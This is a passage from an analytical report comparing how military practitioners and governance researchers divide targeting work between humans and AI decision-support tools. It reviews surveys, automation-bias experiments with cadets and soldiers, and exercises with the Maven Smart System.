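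Some governance researchers make the same complaint about abstraction. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) studied how autonomous technologies affect military decisions. The study, done for the Dutch defence and foreign ministries, argues that any analysis of meaningful human control should centre on how militaries actually choose and approve targets.

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) combined a literature review with interviews of British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It identified technological limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies as problems for battlefield command. The list does not show whether the officers or the lawyers worried more about accountability. The study also predicts that AI will reshape command posts and "military identity". If it does, officers may change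 how they want to divide roles with AI as their idea of the job changes, and a single round of interviews would not capture that shift.

Governance researchers also have a mental model of the military. The Lieber Institute article on deciding with AI systems describes military organisations as eager to adopt an idealised image of decision support, in which technical fixes solve its problems and machines need less and less human judgement. The individuals in these studies mostly don't fit that description. Many of the American respondents called current systems error-prone, and the Finnish staff officers wanted proof of reliability before relying on a machine's picture of the battle. Still, an organisation can accept an image that many of its members doubt, which is consistent with the gap Lushenko found between officers' support for some systems and their trust in them.

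### The engineers in between

Engineers settle much of the division of roles between humans and AI before any officer or lawyer sees the software. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the largest study of what engineers think about military uses of AI. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Office of Net Assessment paid for it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*.

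Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers from traditional defence contractors, Silicon Valley companies and the alumni of university computer science departments. The engineers rated how comfortable they were with different scenarios about military AI. The scenarios differed in how far the work was from the fighting, how destructive the result would be and how closely people supervised the algorithm, according to the abstract reproduced in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, from Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF).

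RAND concluded that no unbridgeable divide appears to exist between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reported that more than three-quarters of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats. But at least a third of the engineers from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared these results with a CSET survey and found in both that most technology professionals were willing to work on defence projects, though their feelings varied with the end use.

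Despite its title, the RAND study compares engineers with other engineers. Almost 20% of those in the defence industry had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% in Silicon Valley, as ExecutiveGov also reported. The survey therefore gives some evidence of how employer and background relate to comfort with military AI, but none of how a serving targeting officer would divide work between humans and AI. It is also old, since the engineers answered before language-model assistants were in common use and before Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

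Even if engineers and officers agreed about the threat, they would not necessarily see the software the same way. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, argue that developers and users may understand little about each other, and that a neglected third group, whom they call integrators, has to translate between them. Their article is theoretical and mainly about decisions to go to war, but one of their historical examples also applies to targeting. They observe that most cryptography is mathematically robust and that its weaknesses mostly arise where people use it. In 1942, the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for Midway. American codebreakers tricked it into using the word again and so learned where the fleet would attack. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, including poor user training.

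A commander who misreads the score of 0.87 would be a similar case. Müller and colleagues observe that people usually attribute such failures to either a design fault or user error. But here the developer could show that the score was correct, and the commander could show that nobody had explained it. An integrator would have been responsible for noticing the problem before the strike.

### Two meanings of "lifecycle"

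Even people who work together on military AI can use a word for months before noticing that they mean different things by it. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, by Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, describes how its four authors found such a difference among themselves while preparing an event for UN consultations in Geneva in June 2026. They are a lawyer, an engineer, a political theorist and a scholar of international relations. Assaad, the engineer, also co-wrote the proposal for meaningful human command.

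To engineers, a lifecycle is a sequence of stages: planning, design, development, deployment, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. Some activities repeat within a stage, but the system moves through the stages in order, so an organisation knows when to carry out each test, legal review or safety check. Lawyers and social scientists often use the term more loosely to mean a continuous interaction between the technology, its users, their institutions and the law. On that view, responsibility develops through the relationships between engineers, buyers, commanders, operators and others, and doesn't belong to any one stage.

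An engineer can ask who set the threshold that put the depot on the target list during design, who tested it and who signed it off. All three may have done their jobs well. Two years later, though, the software may be nominating ten times as many buildings, analysts may have stopped opening the footage, and commanders may be approving forty nominations at once. The same threshold would then affect people who live near a target differently. A safety case written around the original tests might not cover this change, but someone using the broader meaning would be looking for it.

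The broader meaning also has a weakness, because responsibility that develops through relationships may end up belonging to nobody in particular. Dorsey and colleagues partly address this by calling on organisations to document intended uses, assumptions, the limits of a system's performance and each human review, starting at the planning stage. An investigator could then find out who chose the threshold and whether anyone revisited it. Dorsey and colleagues accept that engineering practice already includes much of this, and want to add questions about human judgement, beginning with whether to build the system at all.

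Their essay shows that the two meanings exist and can confuse well-informed people. It can't show how many officers or engineers use each meaning, because it reflects the views of one group of academics.

### The depot strike from both sides

The table below is a reconstruction in which each cell applies a position from one source to the invented strike. Nobody in either group filled it in, and several of the sources are about military AI in general or about weapons. The practitioner rows draw on officers' survey answers, military doctrine and policy, and the Atlantic Council's workshops.

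| Step | Group | Left to the human | Counts as failure | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the depot | Practitioners | Atlantic Council: choose what to focus on among the things the software finds | Atlantic Council: nobody spots a connection hidden in the data | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11: the chain of command |
| | Governance researchers | Dorsey and colleagues: decide beforehand whether to use such software at all | Rosen and Anderson-Samways: software frames the options before a person sees them | Dorsey and colleagues: engineers, buyers, lawyers and commanders together |
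| Analyst checks it | Practitioners | Turunen and Keinonen: interpret a picture from software that has proved reliable | Atlantic Council: identifying targets manually takes too long | Turunen and Keinonen: a person, where legal liability is at stake |
| | Governance researchers | Nadibaidze: compare the output with other sources and challenge it | Blanchard and Bruun: the analyst becomes a passive approver | Bode: more people than the analyst, who may take the blame for errors made elsewhere |
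| Lawyer and planner estimate harm | Practitioners | Lushenko: weigh civilian deaths against soldiers saved, in one officer's view | Lushenko: many civilians die, or the system adds little to the mission | Hepworth and colleagues: the commander, who remains accountable for delegated work |
| | Governance researchers | Woodcock: make a legal judgement that the number can only support | *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*: the number crowds out the context | Article 36: the people who plan or decide on the attack |
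| Commander approves | Practitioners | Lushenko: make the final go or no-go decision, in one officer's view | Atlantic Council: the decision comes too late to matter | Hepworth and colleagues: the commander |
| | Governance researchers | Article 36: make a separate legal judgement about each attack | Article 36: someone approves a killing without knowing why the target came up | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: at least one person able to understand the system and their own responsibility for it |

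The two groups disagree most about the first step, sifting the data. The Atlantic Council's participants would hand this work to AI so that people can get on with deciding. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think that much of the deciding happens during the sifting. At the commander's approval step, both groups want a person to decide and differ mainly over what that person has to know.

The two groups also assign responsibility differently. Military sources usually name a position in a hierarchy, which a commander holds whether or not they understand the score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead set a condition that somebody has to meet. A commander who understood the software would satisfy both, so training is more valuable than either answer alone would suggest.

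Civilian deaths lowered the American officers' trust more than anything else in the survey, so practitioners count civilian deaths as failure, as well as delay and lost missions. But the officers were reacting to how many people died, whereas Article 36 would object to an unexamined strike even if it hit the right building and killed no civilians.

The table probably exaggerates the distance between the groups, because the Atlantic Council was arguing for adopting the technology and most of the governance researchers were writing as critics. A table comparing Finnish officers with Lauren Kahn, who doubts that direct human control always makes a system safer, would show a much smaller gap.

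### Facts, values and words

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a hurried analyst will catch the software's mistakes and whether people tend to trust it too much or too little. Researchers whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where civilian harm would be high, despite widespread fears of automation bias. Others predict that people will defer to the machine. Better experiments could narrow this disagreement.

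Two thought experiments help to separate facts from values. Suppose a large trial found that commanders who took one minute per strike approved as many wrong targets as those who took ten. Someone who opposed fast approvals only because they cause mistakes should drop the objection. Article 36 would probably still object, because its standard for control doesn't depend on the error rate. Now suppose waiting an hour never caused a mission to fail or a soldier to die. Most officers would presumably be happy to wait, so their preference for speed seems to depend largely on facts about combat.

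The officers have values at stake too. No trial could settle whether saving a soldier justifies a civilian death, as one of them thought.

Disagreements about words are easier to fix but can do damage in the meantime. Seraphin and Miles describe how the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" research on viruses in 2014, when scientists had no agreed definition of the term. The pause affected some work on seasonal flu vaccines, although the policy was not meant to cover research on naturally occurring viruses.

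"Autonomy" has a similar problem. The technical experts among Seraphin and Miles's interviewees saw no clear technical boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Interviewees also expected autonomy to arrive through many small upgrades, so regulators are unlikely to receive a finished autonomous system to examine. Decision-support tools could change in the same way. If an update makes the depot software show one recommended target instead of three, the software moves from level 3 to level 4 on the ten-point scale, but the army may not regard it as a new system.

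Wood and colleagues recommend that people name the kind of system they mean. A stricter test is to have them list who does each task, without using the disputed word. If an officer and a campaigner argue about "control" but divide the same twelve tasks between humans and AI in the same way, they were arguing about the word. If their lists differ, they at least know which tasks to discuss.

### Spread within the groups, and common ground

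Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), at the strict end of the governance side, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states agree on rules. The moratorium's scope depends on what "basis" means. If it means the main ground for an attack, strike A might go ahead, because the analyst works from the footage. If it means anything that contributed to the decision, the moratorium would also stop the use of the software that marks vehicles.

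CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* accepts that armed forces will use these tools and proposes that each unit have an officer to spread knowledge about them and record system flaws and user mistakes. This would fit better with the Atlantic Council's plans than with a moratorium. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, goes further and calls insisting on meaningful human control "no longer an adequate response". All three organisations employ people who would normally be considered governance researchers.

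The national security respondents were just as divided. One thought that AI should have no part in national security or intelligence decisions, while another blamed slow adoption on "a culture that confuses caution with control". In AI development, 38% wanted an even balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Reporting only an average for each profession would hide divisions like these, which may be larger than the gap between the professions.

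The groups agree most clearly on testing. Around three-quarters of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents rated model testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risks, a higher share than for any other measure. The Atlantic Council wants operators to experiment with the tools, and Dorsey and colleagues want operators involved from the planning stage and developers still involved after deployment. Seraphin and Miles recommend permanent teams of operators, buyers, policymakers and engineers. Such a team would still have to decide what counts as passing a test. The Atlantic Council's operators would want to know how much faster they can find a command post, while Article 36 would want to know whether the commander can explain why the software picked a particular target.

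## Controlled experiments on how people use the advice

Experiments let researchers observe how people use a machine's advice, while officers in a survey can only predict how they would use it. Researchers can deliberately make the advice wrong, and tell some participants that it came from software and others that it came from a person. Few such experiments have involved military personnel, and the best-known design was first used with civilians.

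### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own country's planes from an adversary's by a few visible features. Participants practised on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback, then completed ten rounds with ten or seven seconds to answer. In the five harder rounds, they could not see one of the features.

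After each answer, a supposed team member gave advice. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The advice was right half the time, at random. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, the participant got no advice and the first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the aircraft was harder to see, and less often if they had done well in practice. When the adviser was fully tested, people changed their answers most often for a human, but when the adviser was still in training, they did so more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a novice analyst.

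Their main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. The estimated chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most, as measured by a short quiz and questions about experience and exposure. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. An hour's introduction to the depot software might then make analysts more willing to follow it before they know enough to question it. But the study compared different people at one moment, and nobody has followed the same analysts as they learn.

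The curve also measures how often people changed their minds, not how often they made mistakes. Someone who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well. To find automation bias, a researcher has to analyze the rounds with wrong advice separately.

### West Point cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment*, the follow-up study by Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point, gave the same task to 236 cadets in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger, had attended university, and had answered in 2022. It counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

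Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The two groups had similar rates of what the researchers call algorithm aversion, or failure to follow correct advice (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians).

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Neither detail had a significant effect on the matched civilians.

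The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it is sensible to listen more to a tested adviser. In this experiment, though, the cadets were responding to an assurance that they could not check and that was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If a headquarters told its analysts that the depot software had passed extensive testing, they would probably rely on it more, whether or not the tests had included farms at harvest time.

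The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, who could have scored 50% by guessing. Horowitz and Kahn had originally argued that the public could stand in for military personnel on this task because there was no reason to expect a difference between the two groups.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The researchers write that they looked for trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. If the percentages covered only those trials, the cadets should have contributed about 260 of them. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice:

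236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 easier trials with AI advice

About half of these should have contained a contradiction, however good the cadets were. Suppose a cadet's first answer is right with probability *p*. Wrong advice contradicts a right answer, and right advice contradicts a wrong one. Since advice was wrong half the time, the chance of a contradiction is:

*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½ = ½

The published total is 516 trials, close to 524 and about twice 260. The civilians' total of 1,592 is also close to the 1,560 expected for all their easier trials with AI advice. Judging by these totals, the percentages appear to cover every such trial, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. That inference conflicts with the paper's description of the filter.

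If the inference is right, 3.9% underestimates how often wrong advice misled a cadet, because half of the trials contained no wrong advice. The researchers' regression uses only the wrong-advice trials and, after adjusting for differences between the groups, estimates the rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Simple division gives nearly the same result.

Even these rates include trials where the advice could not have misled the participant, who had already given the same wrong answer. The last two rows of the table exclude those trials, using the practice scores to estimate roughly how often first answers were right.

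| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Share of wrong-advice trials | 8% | 18% |
| Wrong advice after a right first answer (estimate) | 199 | 414 |
| Share of those trials (estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The cadets still do better, and the gap may be wider than in the published figures. But the practice rounds, unlike the real ones, had no time limit, so the figures in the last row could be far off. If the civilians' first answers were right 65% of the time instead of 52%, the estimate for them would fall from 35% to 28%.

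The denominator matters more for aversion. The 44.4% figure comes from 229 cadet trials in which the AI was right and the cadet did not switch to its answer. Only about 258 trials had correct advice, so if all 229 were rejections, the cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, in most of the 229 trials the cadet's first answer was already right and matched the AI's, so there was nothing to change. With first answers right 77% of the time, that would account for about 199 of them.

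This would leave roughly 60 trials in which a cadet was wrong and the AI could have helped, and perhaps 30 in which the cadet rejected that help. These numbers are too small and uncertain to give a useful rate, so the study does not show that cadets turn down nearly half of the good advice they get. The researchers' conclusion that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice is also weakly supported, because the count of discounted correct advice probably includes many cases in which the person simply agreed with the AI. The researchers caution that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

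### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and it made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25. In the study covered by Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), the researchers did not train anyone, and they write that they cannot establish the cause of their results, although the headline attributes them to this training.

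The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were mostly men, more of them studied science or engineering, and they had three more years to get used to AI. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, so the task was no easier in 2025, and that most civilians would still know little about AI. The point about the task is convincing, but it doesn't separate the effect of West Point's teaching from that of three years of ordinary exposure to chatbots. The researchers accept that this exposure explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background.

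The regression also casts doubt on the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. They still made fewer errors after it adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, but AI background did not itself predict who followed wrong advice. If the lessons had protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have done better within each group too. The regression may have missed such an effect because it looked for a steady rise or fall, and would not detect a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. Another possibility is that West Point's general training in making decisions under pressure matters more than its teaching about AI.

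Trust in AI did not predict errors either. In this experiment, a person's stated attitude to AI gave little indication of whether a wrong recommendation would mislead them. Most of the surveys of officers and cadets measured trust or support, so their results may be a poor guide to who would make such errors.

As groups, though, the cadets and civilians behaved roughly as their beliefs would suggest. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by 7 points. The cadets doubted AI's answers even though they were more enthusiastic than the civilians about its benefits. They were also more worried about its dangers.

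Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but that training against automation bias could be effective. An academy could test this directly and fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half of a year group to such training, then giving everyone the aircraft task a few months later.

### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

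Aircraft identification is a small part of targeting, and it has a right answer. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, studies a task closer to the commander's decision about the depot. According to the abstract, as reproduced on Schneier on Security, the researchers built a detailed replica of an AI-DSS used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

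Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran a study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from decision-support software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

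This is important evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. The sample is far larger than the West Point one, the participants belonged to a military that has used such tools in war, and the task was approving strikes. Shereshevsky complains, with some justification, that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the rubber-stamp assumption so often that it risks becoming untested conventional wisdom.

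The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the key question as whether people would defer *more* to AI than to human analysts. A negative answer, however, would not show how much they defer to either. Suppose staff approve 95 of every 100 strikes that an intelligence officer proposes and 85 of every 100 that the software proposes. They are more wary of the software, but they still approve most of its proposals. If 20 of its 100 proposals are wrong, at least five wrong strikes go ahead even if every rejection is correct.

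It is also unclear whether the participants' wariness was a mistake. An officer who demands more from software before approving a strike that may kill many civilians could be showing algorithm aversion or good sense, depending on how accurate the software is. Someone worried about civilian harm may welcome extra reluctance in these cases, but it is a drawback for someone worried about missing a command post.

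### Explanations as a remedy

The Israeli study also tested "explainable AI", features that show users part of the basis for an output. According to the abstract, these features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

An explanation can make people trust software more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Take a hundred nominations, ninety of them correct, under three invented conditions:

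| What the staff see | Correct nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
| A persuasive explanation | 85 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| An explanation that helps them check | 85 of 90 | 2 of 10 |

Both explanations increase approvals, so both would narrow the gap in approval rates between software and human advisers. Only the one in the last row also increases the number of errors caught. A study that compares approval rates by source cannot show this difference.

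Earlier research outside the military suggests that persuasive explanations are a danger. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations reinforced what users already believed or led them to trust the system too much. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment* found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

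For the depot, a persuasive explanation might read: "Matches earlier command posts: vehicles at night, transmitter within 200 metres." This is accurate and makes the label sound well founded. A more useful explanation would open the footage at the moment the vehicles arrive and include a note that the software was never trained to recognise grain stores. The analyst could then look for trailers. Because this takes longer, an analyst with one minute per building will probably read the short version.

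### Labels on a gunner's screen

In an Australian experiment, by contrast, the software's output made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds, filmed with role players, and aimed a crosshair with a mouse. A stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. The trainee was allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

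In the full set of 24 clips, eight had correct on-screen labels in the style of object-detection software, eight had incorrect labels and eight had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy significantly affected whether trainees made the right decision.

Dobos and colleagues, who describe the scenes as simple, suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The trainees nearly always decided correctly in one of the two settings, but not in the other, where a stranger came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. If the published model is an ordinary logit, as is usual for this sort of experiment, its coefficients imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they shot most of the people carrying cameras, even in the clearer footage.

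So a correct label had plenty of room to help, but apparently it didn't. One reason may be that the trainees had to judge intent, and a box around an object doesn't show why a stranger is walking towards a soldier. Someone who had already decided that the approach was hostile might shoot regardless of the label. The depot's commander could face the same problem, because the software identifies vehicles very well but the decision depends on what the vehicles are there to do.

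Dobos and colleagues also note that they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. The warning may have led them to ignore correct labels as well as incorrect ones. If so, it would be a poor model for training analysts, who need to know when to doubt the software.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. In the clearer cabin clips, the margin of error was wide enough that correct labels could have raised or lowered the 29% by up to about nine percentage points. A change of that size would matter a great deal across thousands of decisions in a war.

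### What this does to the fear of rubber-stamping

All three military experiments are evidence against the claim that military personnel will follow advice because it comes from a machine. The cadets treated AI and human advice almost alike, the Israeli personnel were more wary of the AI, and the Australian trainees seem to have ignored it. Governance researchers who rely on automation bias as a general fact about human psychology have a weaker case than they did a few years ago.

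But an analyst can start approving recommendations without checking them even with no special deference to computers, and several features of these experiments made that less likely than it would be in a headquarters.

**The advice was often wrong.** Half the advice in the aircraft task and half the labels in the Australian clips were wrong. A cadet who was right 77% of the time on their own would have done best by ignoring an adviser that was right 50% of the time. Armies hope to buy much more accurate systems. According to a review that the West Point study cites, people consistently made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This fits an argument Pfaff cites, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

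**The cadets identified the aircraft before they saw the AI's advice.** In the depot strike, the analyst sees the software's label first and looks at the footage afterwards, if at all. Forming a view first may keep people from being misled, but the aircraft experiments can't show this because no group saw the advice first. A headquarters could try it by hiding the label until the analyst has watched the footage and written down what the building appears to be. That would be slow, so it would suit the few targets about to go to the commander better than the whole list of sixty.

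**The experiments did not test whether people notice what the software misses.** Participants judged an aircraft, a stranger or a proposed strike that the researchers had put in front of them. The West Point researchers acknowledge that they could not test errors of omission, such as missing the clinic beside the depot. Many of the governance researchers' worries are about what software leaves out before a person sees anything, and the experiments do not address those worries.

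**The experiments fixed the number of decisions.** Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, consider the volume of targets a more serious risk than deference to the system. In their example, a human-led process finds a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces fifty a day, or about 18,000 a year. Staff who rejected nine out of ten of the system's nominations would be showing extreme aversion to its advice, but would still approve about 1,800 targets. Each strike could be lawful and carefully checked, yet the total destruction could far exceed what the army could have managed before. Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that an army set on maximum destruction might achieve it without software.

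### Repeated use

People who use a tool every day should learn when to trust it, if they find out how its advice turned out. Parakh and Feigh tested what happens when that information comes late. They had 26 civilian video-game players each play six games, commanding a small naval force with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Once a minute, each adviser recommended how many of the five available aircraft to send, and the player had thirty seconds to decide. The score that counted came at the end of each game, after up to seven decisions.

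Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often changed the wrong thing. They tended to blame one of the two advisers, frequently the one whose advice had not caused the bad result. The sample was small and the players had no military training, so the result is only suggestive. The design also made learning hard in a realistic way, because players got badly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the harder games, and so could win with poor advice and lose with good advice.

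A targeting staff has more sources of advice than this and waits longer for results. Suppose the strike on the depot kills nine people when the estimate was two. The fault could lie with the software that labelled the building, the model that predicted casualties or the phone data behind the model. If the staff wrongly blame the labelling software because it is the most visible, the experience will make their trust less well calibrated, because they will start to distrust correct labels and keep using the casualty model. A separate record of each program's recommendations, checked against what investigators later find, would help the staff assign blame correctly.

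Parakh and Feigh cite a study in which people who first saw correct suggestions from an AI relied on it more, and showed more automation bias, than people who first saw an incorrect one. A unit that receives new software during a quiet month, and sees it get easy cases right, may be just as confident in it during a battle on different terrain.

### Fatigue, quotas and rank

The cadets' survey took a median of twelve minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of footage. None of the experiments studied people at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Dobos and colleagues mention that psychologists describe the brain as a "cognitive miser" that simplifies decisions to save effort. On that view, a tired analyst will tend to make whichever choice takes less work. Fatigue should then increase approvals if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, but it might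 increase rejections if approving requires the written reason instead. An army could test this by varying which choice requires a written reason.

A quota would put pressure on analysts to approve targets whether or not they trust the software. Suppose the commander wants forty approved targets by evening and the analyst has found thirty that look sound. The analyst may distrust the software and still approve ten more of its nominations to meet the quota. Lushenko found that American officers can support systems they do not trust, and a quota could lead them to approve those systems' nominations. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same software and nominations, and setting a quota for only one group.

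Rank could make officers more or less likely to follow the advice. In the aircraft task, the adviser was an anonymous team member whom participants could contradict without consequences. In a headquarters, a nomination may arrive with a colonel's endorsement, and rejecting it means disagreeing with the colonel. Much would also depend on which mistakes people are blamed for. An officer who expects blame for ignoring a correct warning will tend to accept the machine's advice, while one who expects blame for a strike on a farm will tend to reject it. Participants in an experiment know that their mistakes haven't killed anyone and won't lead to punishment.

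Finally, an army's procedures can require staff to rely on an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment* notes that if standing instructions tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up, not from the operator's bias. The researchers propose testing this with teams in a laboratory. Half the teams could work under an order to approve every building that scores above 0.8 unless they can prove it is protected, while the other half use their own judgement. A cadet who resisted wrong advice in the aircraft task might well follow the order.

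## Exercises and wargames with AI staff tools

Armed forces already watch whole teams use AI, in exercises where units practise with their own equipment and in wargames where players work through an imaginary conflict. These events include much that the aircraft task left out, such as rank, programs that use each other's output, and handovers between staff. The parts of the plan also have to work together, because the best weapon for striking the depot is no use if its launcher is out of range or has no missiles left.

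Organisers give up a lot of control in return. Laboratory researchers can repeat a trial hundreds of times with the same planted error, but an exercise may happen only once and have no agreed right answer. The people who run it often want the tool to succeed.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has developed the Maven Smart System since late 2020. Maven marks possible targets in satellite and drone images and carries requests to strike them up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had used "more than two thousand".

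The claim has been widely repeated. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* called it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* wrote that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload", a more specific claim than that they had matched a performance. Probasco studied how the corps developed the software and deliberately left out operational details, including the measure on which the two cells were equal. For the study, the research team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system.

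The two thousand figure probably covers far more than a targeting cell. In *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a wartime Air Force news release, Orban described the cell as a "25-person team". The U.S. Air Force's statistical summary, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), counted 1,966 people in the entire air operations centre on 21 March 2003. The centre ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties in thirty days, but only 842 missions went to the fleeting or newly found targets that most resemble the corps' task.

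The corps used five fewer people than the 25-person cell. It used one person for every hundred in the whole centre, but many of the centre's staff were managing airspace or scheduling tanker aircraft. Counting only the cell would understate how much Maven reduced staffing, because the cell had outside help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War From Afar* describes specialists in the United States helping with about 50 time-sensitive targets a day. A fair comparison would count everyone who contributed to targeting, including the company engineers who sat beside the corps's soldiers during exercises.

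### Where the work went

Maven did change the work, whatever the right ratio is. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that gathering data had taken 97% of the time and left 3% for analysis. From the accounts by CSIS and Probasco, the tasks divide roughly as follows:

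| Task | Before Maven | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data and moving it between systems | Staff | Mostly gone as a human task |
| First look through the images | Analysts, who could not watch all of them | Software |
| Confirming what an object is | Analysts | Analysts, who validate the software's labels |
| Matching a weapon to a target | Staff | Software proposes and ranks; a person chooses |
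| Adjusting detection when the weather changes | Analysts, by looking harder | Company engineers, after soldiers report a problem |
| Choosing, dismissing and approving targets | Staff and commander | Staff and commander |

Governance researchers care most about the tasks that remain with humans, so it matters how much time people have for them. Army leaders hoped that a firing unit could make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting dismissals as well as approvals. If the unit's cell had twenty people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. A single commander approving all of them would have less than four seconds for each. If a headquarters used the time Maven saved to cut its staff, none of that time would be left for checking.

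Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, which is an example of calibrated trust. GZERO Media (2026) relays a less reassuring account from the journalist Katrina Manson, about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Both accounts are plausible, because it is much easier to notice that a model is missing half the vehicles in snow than to spot one wrong label among fifty good ones.

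The corps' speed measurements give little information about such errors. According to Army Times, the corps took 743 minutes in the first exercise to send a target's details digitally to the unit that would strike it, and less than one minute by 2024. The target in that first exercise was an inflatable tank in the open, which in a war would be a decoy.

### Generative AI in the planning room

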